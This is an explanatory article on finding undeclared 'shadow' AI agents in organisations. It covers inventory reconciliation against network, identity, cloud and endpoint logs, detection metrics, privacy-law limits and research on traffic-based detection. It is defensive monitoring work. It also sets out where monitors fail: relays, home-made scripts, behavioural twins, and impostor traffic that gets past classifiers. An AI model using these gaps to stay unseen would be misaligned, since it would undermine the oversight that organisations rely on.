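# Shadow AI agents: finding undeclared autonomous software in an organisation and setting response time targets

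## What a shadow agent is and how it comes to run unnoticed

A shadow AI agent, also called a shadow agent or undeclared agent, is an AI agent that runs inside an organisation but does not appear in its register of approved agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or changing records. Security teams look for shadow agents by comparing the register with the traces that running software leaves in network traffic, login records and logs. Some organisations also set deadlines for dealing with the agents they find. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit body, 82% of organisations reported agents they had not known about. Token Security, which sells agent security products, commissioned the survey.

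### What makes software an agent

Software counts as an agent when it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a web browser. The model can be on the same machine or reached over the internet. Canale and Soulis (2026) adopted this definition in *Detecting Shadow AI* for their open-source detector for Windows computers.

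An accounts clerk who wants to chase last month's unpaid invoices could use a chatbot or an agent. With a chatbot, she pastes a list of customers into a web page, gets back a draft reminder, and sends the emails herself. With an agent, she types the request once. The program passes it to the model, which replies with a first step, such as opening the invoice folder. The program opens the folder and sends the contents back to the model, which picks out the overdue invoices and replies with the next step, looking up the customers' addresses. This loop repeats until the reminders have gone out from her account. The agent may use the same model as the chatbot, but it also has the loop and tools for tasks such as opening files and sending emails.

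Software can meet the definition whatever its brand or size, so both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines can qualify. A program that calls a model once to categorise a support ticket does not qualify, because it has no loop.

Governments define agents differently. On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance from six national agencies on adopting agentic AI. In it, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe agents by what they are for, which is to pursue loosely specified goals, make long-term plans and work without continuous human intervention. That description suits a manager deciding whether to deploy an agent. It is less useful for searching a thousand laptops, because a laptop's records contain connections and processes but no goals. The three-part definition works better for finding agents.

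### From shadow IT to shadow agents

The term "shadow agent" comes from shadow IT, an older name for technology that people use at work without the IT department's knowledge. *Shadow IT*, guidance published in 2023 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the term to any unknown asset in business use, from a smart doorbell on the office network to a personal cloud account with company files in it. People rarely mean harm by it. They run out of storage, need to share a file with a supplier, or lose patience with the official process for requesting a tool, so they find their own solution. An unknown asset might carry no risk or a critical one, according to the guidance, and the organisation does not know which. The same is true of agents. An agent missing from the register is a shadow agent, even if it does useful work for months without a mistake.

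Shadow AI is the part of shadow IT that consists of AI tools, and it began with chatbots. Employees pasted text into a web page, and the worry was that confidential material would leave the company. Canale and Soulis recall that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Security teams could at least watch for such uploads, because the traffic ran from a browser to a well-known site. In a September 2026 briefing quoted in IT Pro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the NCSC predicted that where security policies cannot meet business needs, staff will keep adopting AI services before their employers have had time to assess them.

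Employees may disclose information to an outside service, but agents add the risk of what software does inside the organisation's own systems. An agent can, for example, query databases and change production records with no human overseeing it, according to *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026). An agent on an employee's computer has that employee's rights, so it can open, delete or send whatever she can, and the logs will usually show her name beside the action. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports the NCSC's warning that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent could gain access to the same data and services,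 with the same privileges.

### How an undeclared agent appears

The most familiar case is a coding tool that a developer installs. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot run on developers' laptops, some as standalone programs and some as code editor extensions. Analysts, marketers and managers increasingly use similar desktop agents. These products are the easiest undeclared agents to recognise because each has a name, a publisher and files in predictable places.

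A home-made agent has no installer, product name or digital signature. An analyst writes a short script that calls a model in a loop and runs the commands it returns. The script exists only as a text file that a general-purpose interpreter such as Python executes, so the agent leaves few fixed marks to search for. Canale and Soulis call the person behind it "the builder" and stress that builders are not hiding anything.

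Other agents run entirely on a supplier's servers. Many organisations subscribe to software hosted this way, and the supplier may add an agent feature that an employee can switch on in a settings page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists such "feature toggles" among the ways agents arrive without any formal purchase. The agent works on data the supplier already holds. Because nobody installs anything, a search of endpoints (the organisation's own laptops, desktops and servers) will not find it.

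An outside application can also get in through an OAuth grant. OAuth is the mechanism behind the pop-up window that asks whether an application may, for instance, read a user's mail and calendar. If the user agrees, the mail service issues the application a token, a string of characters that gives it limited access to the account without revealing the password. The application can typically use this access until the grant expires or somebody revokes it, even when the user is away. If the application is an agent, one click has given it ongoing access inside the organisation, and the only local trace may be a line in the records of the identity provider, the system that manages the organisation's accounts and logins.

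Finally, agents can create other agents. The joint guidance of the six agencies notes that some systems spawn sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Canale and Soulis add that a finished agent can leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs, installed packages and sometimes an automation that itself calls a model. One common leftover is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server might let an agent query a database or control a browser. It extends what every connected agent can do, and a local one runs with the permissions of the user's account, but it is not itself an agent because it has no model or loop of its own. Canale and Soulis say they know of no measurement of how often agents build other agents without human involvement.

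### The declared inventory and its gaps

All these agents are undeclared because they are missing from the declared inventory, the organisation's list of approved agents with the owner, purpose and permissions of each. DataRobot's *Shadow agents*, a page from a company that sells AI software, also includes each agent's tools and data sources among the details to record. An entry for the clerk's invoice agent might name the head of accounts as owner, give the purpose as "reminders for invoices more than 30 days overdue", and record that the agent may read one folder and send mail from one address.

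Each field matters once something goes wrong. The owner can say whether a strange action was intended, a reviewer can compare the action with the agent's stated purpose, and whoever has to stop the agent can see from its permissions which keys to withdraw. The six agencies also recommend that organisations refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from the register, and that they periodically reconcile the register with the agents actually running, which means matching the two lists and writing down the differences.

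Entries are often missing because no approval step exists when an agent is created. People outside the team hear about software purchases because these involve a contract and a budget, but a team needs neither to write a script or switch on a plugin, which the Cloud Security Alliance compares to assembling a shortcut. Where an approval process does exist, it may be so slow that people bypass it, which DataRobot treats as the root of the problem. DataRobot has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the NCSC's list of reasons for shadow IT, written before agents were common, also includes slow request processes.

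An agent can also outlast the employment of the person who built it, because the scheduled job that starts it every morning keeps running under a service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person). Any entry for the agent then names an owner who no longer answers, and if there is no entry, the one person who could have written it is gone. Few organisations have a routine that would catch this. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security paid for, 59% reported clear documentation of what their agents are for, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring them.

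Shadow agents are hardest to notice when they develop from software that has already been approved. tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026), an essay on an engineer's blog, describes a long-approved service that becomes an agent through a three-line code change. The colleague who reviews the change looks for bugs and security holes, and is not trained to notice that the program can now choose its own actions. The service keeps its name, its owner and its entry on the list of approved software, although that entry is now out of date. Its calls to a model look like its usual traffic. The essay explains how this can happen but gives no figures on how often it does.

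### Routes to a model

Every agent has to reach a model, so the connection between the two is an obvious place to look. But there are several routes, and they look quite different from outside. The examples below come from Canale and Soulis's catalogue.

| Route | Examples | What an observer of the network can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral | An encrypted connection to the provider's service |
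| Aggregator, which resells many providers' models | OpenRouter | A connection to the aggregator, whichever model answers |
| Relay, which passes requests on under a different network name | A self-hosted LiteLLM server | A connection to an arbitrary name, possibly an innocuous one |
| Local model | Ollama, LM Studio | No model traffic, because the model runs on the same machine |

Even the first row is less clear-cut than it looks, because cloud platforms such as Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock resell providers' models under the customer's own subdomain. Many providers also share a content-delivery network, a set of servers that carries traffic for many unrelated sites.

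Moving an agent from one route to another is easy. Most agents read the model's address from a single setting, and changing that line sends the agent's requests through a relay instead of directly to the provider, while its work stays the same. A security team that watches only for the names of the big providers will therefore miss agents that use the other routes, including those whose developers only wanted a cheaper model and weren't trying to evade anyone.

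### Time to detect, time to contain

A shadow agent that is eventually stopped goes through four stages. First, it starts running. Then a person or monitoring tool notices it (detection). An analyst works out what it is, who owns it and what it can reach (investigation). Finally, someone stops it from acting, for example by ending the process or revoking its keys (containment).

The time to detect runs from when the agent starts until it is detected. The time to investigate runs from detection until the analyst has identified the agent. The time to contain also begins at detection and ends when the agent can no longer act, so it usually includes the investigation. Suppose an agent starts at 9:00 on Monday and a scan detects it at 9:00 on Wednesday. The analyst identifies it by 13:00, and a colleague revokes its access at 15:00. The time to detect is 48 hours, the time to investigate is four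 hours, and the time to contain is six hours. In an urgent case, the team may cut off the agent's access first and investigate afterwards.

A response time target is a deadline that an organisation sets for investigating or containing an agent, counted from detection. In the example, the agent ran for 54 hours, but a team with an eight-hour containment target would have met it comfortably because the first 48 hours passed before detection. A tighter target would not have shortened those 48 hours.

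### Precision and recall

Two further measures of a detector are precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real agents that it flags. For example, an organisation might have 20 shadow agents on its laptops and a detector that raises 25 alerts, each about a different program. If 15 of the alerts are for shadow agents and ten are for ordinary software, precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the other five agents go unnoticed.

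The team could tighten the rule so that only connections to well-known providers count. The detector might then raise ten alerts, nine of them correct. Precision would rise to 90%, but recall would fall to 45%. The better setting depends on what happens after an alert. Canale and Soulis made precision a requirement because their detector shows the user a notice that she must acknowledge, so every false alert interrupts somebody who has done nothing wrong. A team whose analysts check each alert without interrupting users can accept more false alerts in order to miss fewer agents.

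Precision is also easier to measure than recall. A team can measure precision by checking what share of its alerts are correct. To measure recall, it needs the total number of agents, including those that raised no alert, and nobody in a working organisation has that figure. Reliable figures for recall therefore come mostly from tests in which the experimenters planted the agents.

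## How declared inventories are compared with traffic and runtime logs

Reconciliation compares the declared inventory with a list of the agents actually running. The second list is harder to obtain because no single log contains it, so a security team has to build it from several sources designed for other purposes.

### The procedure

The team first collects observations, each of which is one trace from one source, such as a network log line showing a laptop connecting to Anthropic at 10:14, or a process called claude.exe in a list of running programs. Each observation needs a time and, where the source supplies them, a machine and a user account. The team also has to choose a period to cover, because an agent that runs only on the first of each month won't appear in a week of logs taken mid-month.

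Next, the team merges the observations into one record per agent, user and machine. A developer's use of Claude Code might appear forty times a day in the network log, once in the process list and once as a settings folder on disk, but all of these belong to one agent. Microsoft's security product, Defender, counts the same way, treating each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists one agent.

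Analysts also need to know how recent and reliable the evidence in each record is. The detector that Canale and Soulis built for Windows gives each finding one of four levels: active (running or connected now), recent (used in the last 30 days), installed, or residue (data left behind by a removed program). It separately rates confidence as high for an install path or a vendor's digital signature, medium for a file name or a pattern of behaviour, and low for a connection to an address that many websites share.

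The third step is to match each record to the register using a matching key, the set of fields that must agree before two entries count as the same agent. A register describes agents by owner and purpose, while logs contain process names, accounts and addresses. For example, the register might list the accounts clerk's invoice agent as "Invoice reminders", owned by the head of accounts. If the agent is a home-made script, the records from the clerk's laptop contain only python.exe, her account name and a connection to a model provider. The two entries have no words in common, so they match only if the register also holds a technical identifier, such as the script's location or the machine and account it runs under.

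A key can also be too coarse. If a record lists the agent type only as "Python script", two different agents that one analyst runs on the same laptop share one record, so approval of the first also covers the second.

The team then sorts the results into agents that are declared and observed, observed but undeclared, or declared but not observed. Some undeclared records don't need an analyst's review. Canale and Soulis's detector raises a warning only when a tool is unapproved, is at least installed, and was detected with medium or high confidence.

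Finally, each undeclared agent needs an owner who can decide its future. The account name usually identifies the first person to ask. If the agent runs under a service account, the team may have to find out who requested the account or whose budget pays for the cloud subscription. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems in which organisations phased out some systems after discovery, replaced others, and kept the rest under either the IT department or the business unit. If an agent stays, its owner writes the missing register entry, and the next reconciliation should match the agent to that entry.

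### What each source records and misses

A web proxy is a server that an organisation routes its staff's web traffic through. Its log records the time, the destination and usually the machine or signed-in user. Discovery products compare the destinations with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, and its product is designed to find only those, as Canale and Soulis note. The log does not name the program that opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider produce nearly identical entries. Laptops away from the office bypass the proxy unless they run a local proxy client, and local models generate no outside traffic. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer encryption standard, also hides the destination's name inside the connection, although DNS lookups and IP addresses can still reveal it.

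Before a program connects to a model provider, it usually looks up the provider's name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The organisation's DNS server can log these lookups, which helps on servers where nobody has installed a sensor. Wallarm sells such monitoring, and its documentation, *Shadow AI*, describes collecting lookups of model providers' names from pods, the units in which software runs on a Kubernetes cluster. The product groups its findings by namespace, a labelled section of the cluster. These signals identify the component and where it runs, but not the content of its calls, and a customer-service chatbot and an agent produce the same lookup. The number of lookups doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because an agent that keeps one connection open all day needs only one.

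Records from the identity provider cover agents that never run on the organisation's hardware. When a user approves an OAuth grant, the provider records the application, the user, the permissions and the date. The grant stays on the list even when the agent is inactive. But a calendar tool that follows fixed rules and one that runs a model in a loop can ask for identical permissions, so an analyst still has to find out what the application does. Service account logins show that an account is in use, but they don't always show which program is using it, because several may share its credentials. The identity provider has no record of a key that an outside service issues directly to a developer.

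Some of this comparison would be easier if every agent had its own identity. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from connected platforms, including Salesforce Agentforce and Amazon AgentCore, now receive an identity in Entra, its identity provider, with the rollout due to finish in December. This covers only agents on platforms that an administrator has connected, so a script that runs under an employee's own login gets no separate identity this way.

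Cloud audit logs can help find agents that use a model through a cloud platform. On Amazon Web Services, this log is CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, requests to models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, count as management events, which CloudTrail records by default. A team can therefore list every cloud account that calls a model and look for those missing from the register. Wallarm uses the same signal. However, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway*, written while AgentCore was in preview, customers must switch on and pay extra for logging of requests through the AgentCore platform's gateway. Even with this logging on, CloudTrail does not record calls to providers outside Amazon's cloud.

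On a laptop, the operating system's process table lists every running program with its owner and the program that started it. Its connection table lists every open connection with the remote address and the process that opened it. Together they identify the program that is connecting to the model, which the proxy log does not. The connection table records addresses but not domain names, and many providers share addresses with unrelated sites. Canale and Soulis recover the domain name from the computer's cache of recent DNS answers, which works only until the entry expires a few minutes later. A few providers, including Anthropic, reserve an address range for their own service, so the address alone is enough to identify them.

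A sensor's privileges determine how much of the process table it can read. ServiceNow's *Running process-based discovery platform coverage and properties* (2026), documentation from a seller of IT management software, gives the defaults for the company's collector. On Windows, the collector covers all running processes if it runs under the powerful Local System account. On Linux, it covers only the processes of its own service account until an administrator grants it more privileges. Programs inside virtual machines, containers or the Linux environment built into Windows do not appear in the host's process tables, whichever account the sensor uses.

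Both tables also describe a single moment, so a script that runs for five seconds between two hourly scans does not appear in them. Continuous logging can record these short runs. Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool for Windows, records each process start and network connection and, if an administrator enables it, each DNS lookup along with the process that made it. Continuous logging produces much more data, however, and these logs contain neither settings nor a list of installed software.

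Many ordinary software inventories scan only the standard program folders. ServiceNow's *Running process-based discovery* (2026) gives examples of what these scans miss, including a Python interpreter in a user's personal folder. Home-made agents often run on such an interpreter.

Configuration files reveal agents that are not running at the time of the scan. Many products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, list their MCP servers in a file in the user's profile. The OPENAI_BASE_URL setting can hold the address to which an agent sends its requests, and an unfamiliar address may belong to a relay. However, folders can remain after the program that created them has been removed. Developers can also define MCP servers in a file inside a single project, which a scan of only user profiles will miss.

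The table below shows how Canale and Soulis rated six approaches, including their own tool, against what an organisation might want. They based the ratings on each approach's design, not on measured performance. Encrypted traffic analysis means inferring which agent or model is in use from the sizes and timing of network packets.

| Approach | Named products | Home-made agents | Local models | Laptops off the network | Identifies the user |
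|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and cloud-application discovery | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Encrypted traffic analysis | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Endpoint software inventory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Vendor discovery of local agents | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous endpoint logging | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

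No row has a "yes" for home-made agents. The reason lies in what such an agent leaves on a machine.

### Six layers of evidence and nine classes of agent

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on an endpoint into six layers:

- **Identity:** the program's file name, install path, publisher and digital signature.
- **Runtime:** its command line, the processes that started it and those it starts, and the modules it loads.
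- **Network:** its open connections and the service at the other end, plus any port on which a local model listens.
- **Installation:** entries in the list of installed programs, editor and browser extensions, and software packages.
- **Configuration:** settings folders, MCP server definitions and the address of the model.
- **History:** the traces Windows keeps of programs that ran, and the date on which an agent's history folder last changed.

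Runtime and network evidence shows current activity, while the other four layers show what somebody installed or used. The same paper sorts agents and related software into nine classes and marks where each usually appears. In the table, "main" means a primary signal and "minor" means a secondary or occasional one.

| Class | Identity | Runtime | Network | Installation | Configuration | History |
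|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI) | Main | Main | Main | Minor | Main | Main |
| Desktop agents (Claude Desktop) | Main | Minor | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Code editors built around AI (Cursor, Windsurf) | Main | Minor | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Agents inside other editors (GitHub Copilot, Cline) | Minor | Minor | Main | Main | Main | Minor |
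| Local model runtimes (Ollama, LM Studio) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Agentic browsers and extensions (Perplexity Comet) | Main | Minor | None | Main | Minor | Main |
| Frameworks for building agents (CrewAI, AutoGen) | None | Minor | Main | Main | Minor | None |
| Home-made agents | None | Main | Main | None | Minor | None |
| Supporting infrastructure (MCP servers, relays) | Minor | Main | Minor | Minor | Main | None |

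The network entry for browsers is "none" because the detector is designed to leave browser traffic to the web proxy. The classes overlap. Claude Code can run as an extension inside another company's editor, start several MCP servers and reach its model through an aggregator, so one agent may fall into three or four rows. Some rows also hold software that is not itself an agent, such as a model runtime or an MCP server. A team that counts each of these as a shadow agent will inflate its total.

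A home-made agent leaves the identity and installation layers empty, because it is only a script that an interpreter runs. The history layer records that python.exe ran, but thousands of harmless scripts leave the same record. The remaining evidence is in the runtime and network layers, and also in the configuration layer if the builder put the model's address in a system setting instead of in the script.

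Canale and Soulis compared two extreme cases on one workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, from its install path to its project-history folder. A short Python agent they wrote to imitate it left only two traces, a connection to Anthropic's address range and a command shell it had started. Either trace alone is weak evidence of an agent, because a simple chat client also connects to a model and many ordinary tools start a shell.

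One rule classes a process as a probable agent only if it communicates with a model and has started a shell or interpreter, either directly or through a child process. It misses agents that edit files or send web requests from within their own process, because these agents never start a shell.

### Microsoft's discovery of local agents

Commercial tools mostly avoid this difficulty by searching for named products. Microsoft's is a useful example because its documentation is public and many organisations already run Microsoft security software. On 1 May, Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, its control panel for agents, and announced a preview of shadow AI discovery through Defender and Intune, its device management service.

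Discovery works on devices that already report to Defender. According to documentation quoted by Canale and Soulis, Defender identifies an agent when it observes the agent's process running. The inventory shows the agent's name, version, process, device and user, the time Defender first saw it, and any MCP servers Defender could find. According to Microsoft, it also shows whether the agent has automatic approval switched on, which lets it act without asking the user each time. The customer needs a Plan 2 licence and must run Microsoft's antivirus in active mode, so a company that uses another antivirus gets no inventory. The feature provides only discovery and investigation and raises no alerts, so somebody has to check the inventory.

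Microsoft lists 23 supported entries, some of which are different forms of the same product. The list includes Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, ChatGPT Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. Such a list cannot include a script that an analyst wrote last week or a commercial agent released last week. Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in Microsoft's documentation for agents without a product name.

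Coverage also varies between Microsoft's own pages. The documentation of local discovery mentions Windows endpoints, while a Microsoft blog post cites more than 20 agents across Windows and macOS. A separate shadow AI page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, as Microsoft (2026) described it in August, detects seven named agents and can block one of them, OpenClaw. With an additional network service, that page also shows how many different domains an agent contacted and how much data it sent. All these features are previews and may change. Anyone who sees "no shadow agents found" should first check which products the tool was looking for.

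The same portal also holds Microsoft's list of registered agents, so an analyst can compare registered and discovered agents in one place. Microsoft stores registered agents in a table called AgentsInfo and shows agents found on laptops under a separate tab. The table keeps several snapshots of each agent over time. Microsoft warns in its instructions that an analyst who exports the table without selecting the latest snapshot will count the same agent several times.

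A registry entry is also weak evidence that anyone approved the agent. Once an administrator connects an outside platform such as Salesforce, Microsoft automatically copies that platform's agents into the registry, even if nobody in the organisation has reviewed them. If the team treats the registry as its declared inventory, these agents count as declared from the day they appear. To avoid that, the inventory needs a field for who approved each agent and when, and an agent with that field empty should count as undeclared.

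Checking the declared inventory matters more as other controls come to depend on it. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview in which Intune marks a device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, which can cut the device off from company data.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 200 agents in its register. Over 30 days its sensors produce 260 merged records, and 150 of them match a register entry. That leaves 110 agents observed but undeclared and 50 declared but unseen. In real comparisons, errors distort these counts.

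The count of 110 shadow agents will probably fall once an analyst works through both lists. Failed matches are a good place to start, because each one puts the same agent on both lists, once as an undeclared record and once as an unseen entry. A match can fail because the register lists a laptop by its asset number and Defender lists it by its device name, or because an employee's surname has changed. If the analyst finds 20 such pairs, the number of matched agents rises to 170 and both lists shrink by 20.

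Duplicates come next. One kind can arise when the proxy lists an agent under the laptop's network address, the endpoint sensor lists it under the user's name, and the merging step fails to join the two records. Windows services cause another kind. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis found background services belonging to Claude Desktop and Codex that ran under the SYSTEM account even when nobody was using the applications. If the key includes the account name, such a service appears as a second agent with a different "user". Suppose that 15 of the remaining undeclared records are duplicates.

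Some records do not correspond to an agent in use. The same workstation still had folders from Cursor, Ollama and Comet, which were no longer installed. An earlier version of the detector also reported leftover files from GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a machine that did not have it, because Copilot's editor extension had started to use the same folder and the catalogue was out of date. Suppose ten records are removed for these reasons.

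| Stage | Observed | Matched | Undeclared | Declared but unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 260 | 150 | 110 | 50 |
| After repairing 20 failed matches | 260 | 170 | 90 | 30 |
| After merging 15 duplicates | 245 | 170 | 75 | 30 |
| After removing 10 leftovers and misread folders | 235 | 170 | 65 | 30 |

The 65 remaining records are candidates for shadow agents, and each needs an owner. Some will be approved agents that someone forgot to add to the inventory. Others will be experiments their builders forgot, and a few may have permissions that nobody would have approved.

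Each of the 30 unseen entries may be an agent that was retired without anyone updating the register, never went into service, or runs only once a quarter. The agent may also be running where the sensors can't detect it, such as on a supplier's servers, inside a container, or on a laptop whose sensor has stopped working. Canale and Soulis's detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so a missing summary is noticeable.

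When a declared agent does not appear in the traffic or runtime logs, its owner can usually confirm with one reply whether it ran. If 30 declared agents are missing from the logs and owners confirm that 12 of them ran during the period, the sensors missed those 12 and would miss undeclared agents in the same places. Those undeclared agents would appear in neither the inventory nor the logs, so estimating their number takes a separate method.

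Reviewers should also check a sample of the 170 matches. If the register approves Claude Code for one department and the key compares only product names, copies in other departments will match too, and the undeclared list will be too short. A match also doesn't show that the agent still does what its entry describes. A reviewer who picks 20 matches and compares each agent's actual permissions with those in the register will catch some of both errors.

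### Limits from privacy and labour law

Reconciliation relies on one record per agent, user and machine, and these records also show what employees do at work. In the European Union, that brings them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis explain what this means for a detector that scans every laptop every hour.

The employer first needs a legal basis, typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Public authorities cannot rely on that basis for their official tasks and need another. Consent rarely works, because an employee is seldom free to refuse an employer. The employer must also tell staff about the processing when it collects the data. If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must assess in writing beforehand whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise assuming that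 an hourly scan of every laptop needs such an assessment.

The GDPR also limits collection to what the purpose requires. To find out which agents run, a team needs the names of tools and services but not what people typed. Canale and Soulis's detector therefore does not read prompts, conversations or file contents. It records that an access key exists without storing the key, and it keeps only the host name from a model's web address. Many proxy logs hold far more, so a team that uses them for reconciliation should extract only the fields it needs.

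Even if the employer selects log fields carefully, hourly records of an agent's activity on one person's laptop add up to a timeline of her working day. The employer therefore has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them. Removing user names from the reports gives limited protection, because most laptops have one user. Canale and Soulis treat even a list of tools per device as personal data.

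French labour law also requires employers to tell employees about a device before using it to collect information about them. Companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing a means of monitoring staff. Any restriction of employees' rights must be justified by the task and proportionate to its aim, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive. The CNIL's *Travail & Données personnelles*, a leaflet on IT tools at work, lists what employers must tell each employee, including the purpose and legal basis of the monitoring, who receives the data, how long the employer keeps it, and the rights to object, to see and correct the data, and to complain to the CNIL.

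Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance to administrators that its scans run silently, without notifying users. They also recommend a silent first phase, so that the team can correct its list of approved tools before any employee sees a warning. In France, an employer can leave out pop-up warnings during such a trial, but it must still inform staff, and consult the works council where required, before the first scan.

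## What theory says detection can and cannot do

Some limits on finding shadow agents follow from logic or arithmetic, so a security team can work them out before installing any sensors. Each limit depends on assumptions, several of which do not hold in ordinary offices.

### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis argue that a detector cannot work on its own if it flags every program that behaves like an agent, keeping a connection to a remote service and running commands between messages. Such a detector would need no list of products, so it could look for home-made agents, which have no product name to search for.

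Everything a sensor can record about a running program can be divided into identity and behaviour. Identity is any text that names a particular product or service, such as the name of a publisher, package or host, or an address range reserved for one provider. Behaviour is everything else, including the processes the program starts, the files it touches, and the number, length, timing and volume of its connections. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour because they show what kind of program is running but not which product.

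Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically but have different identities. For example, a script might contact a model every few seconds and pass commands to a shell. If its author replaces the model's address with that of a public package index, the result is an ordinary automation script that starts the same processes and opens connections in the same pattern.

To prove this, let β(p) be the behaviour of a program p, and let f be a detector whose verdict depends only on β. If a and b are twins, then β(a) = β(b), so f(a) = f(b). If only a is an agent, the detector either misses a or raises a false alarm about b.

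A detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no does no better. Twins get the same score, so any threshold that catches 80% of the agents also flags 80% of their twins. If a group consists of agents and one exact twin for each, half the alerts will be wrong at every threshold.

Canale and Soulis rightly call the result trivial. Its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins, and on a developer's laptop many do. For example, `npm install`, the command developers use to add software packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts through a shell. In Canale and Soulis's tests, two rules that used only process structure and connections flagged every twin.

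Adding the identity of the service at the other end solves the problem only when that service is on a list of known model providers. If an agent connects to an unlisted relay and its twin connects to another unfamiliar server, the detector has two unknown names and no basis for treating them differently, so the proof applies again.

### Timing and traffic volume

It is easy to build software that behaves exactly like an agent, but real automation rarely matches one in every detail. A model usually sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of an answer. Both patterns count as behaviour, and the proof does not rule out a detector that uses them to separate agents from software that only resembles them. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, but they tested only the structural rules and left a detector based on timing and volume to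 future work.

Traffic to AI models differs from ordinary web traffic. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) reports that about 9% of connections to AI models send more data than they receive, against about 0.5% of ordinary web connections. Connections to models also last about twice as long, with a median of 1,292 milliseconds against 643, and carry data at about a tenth of the rate. Cisco sells network equipment, and its figures cover model traffic in general, not agents specifically. They also compare model traffic only with web traffic, but agents are harder to distinguish from other automated programs, such as nightly backups, which also send more data than they receive.

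Nair and Kurup (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, built a classifier that uses these differences. They want routers to prioritise agents' traffic, so they need to reject traffic falsely labelled as an agent's. In simulation, the classifier accepted 96% of genuine agent connections but also 30% of impostors. One of its five inputs was the number of steps in the agent's chain of tool calls, which a gateway would have to supply because packets do not reveal it. Without that input, the classifier accepted 46% of impostors.

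On a real Linux network stack, a four-input version of the classifier rejected all 20 impostors that behaved like bulk transfers but failed to reject six that copied the agents' message pattern. When Nair and Kurup added artificial network delay, one of the timing measurements no longer distinguished agents from people. They generated the traffic themselves using Cisco's statistics, so the results show how well a classifier works on traffic with that pattern, but not whether real agents produce it.

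Other researchers report much higher accuracy on an easier problem, which is identifying the model or agent that produced traffic already known to come from AI. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models. From packet sizes, directions and timing alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the ten models). It has no category for other traffic, such as a package download. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a similar attack that identifies which agent produced a stretch of encrypted traffic.

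In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks and tried to infer from the traffic which of five kinds of work each agent was doing. The best of 13 methods was right 73% of the time. When they retrained eight of the methods on only the agents' calls to models, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, and when they removed those calls, it fell by 4.3. Some of the identifying information is therefore in the model calls, which fits the idea that these calls have a recognisable rhythm. However, every recording came from an agent, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary automation has the same rhythm.

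A test on websites suggests that a detector can score perfectly for a reason its designers didn't expect. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser, and trained detectors to separate these from sessions by human visitors and bots. They expected agents to show a cycle of pausing, thinking and acting, so they designed four timing measurements to capture it. The detectors caught every agent, even when the agent replayed recorded human mouse movements. But detection stayed at 100% after the researchers removed all four timing measurements, because the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long clicks lasted were enough.

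Those two measurements detect Playwright, the automation tool that passed the agent's actions to the browser. A fixed script that uses Playwright to click through the same pages would probably leave the same traces without a model. Choudhary and colleagues did not test that case, because they simulated their bots by drawing numbers from statistical distributions. Their result shows that the thinking pauses were unnecessary in this experiment, but the pauses may still carry information.

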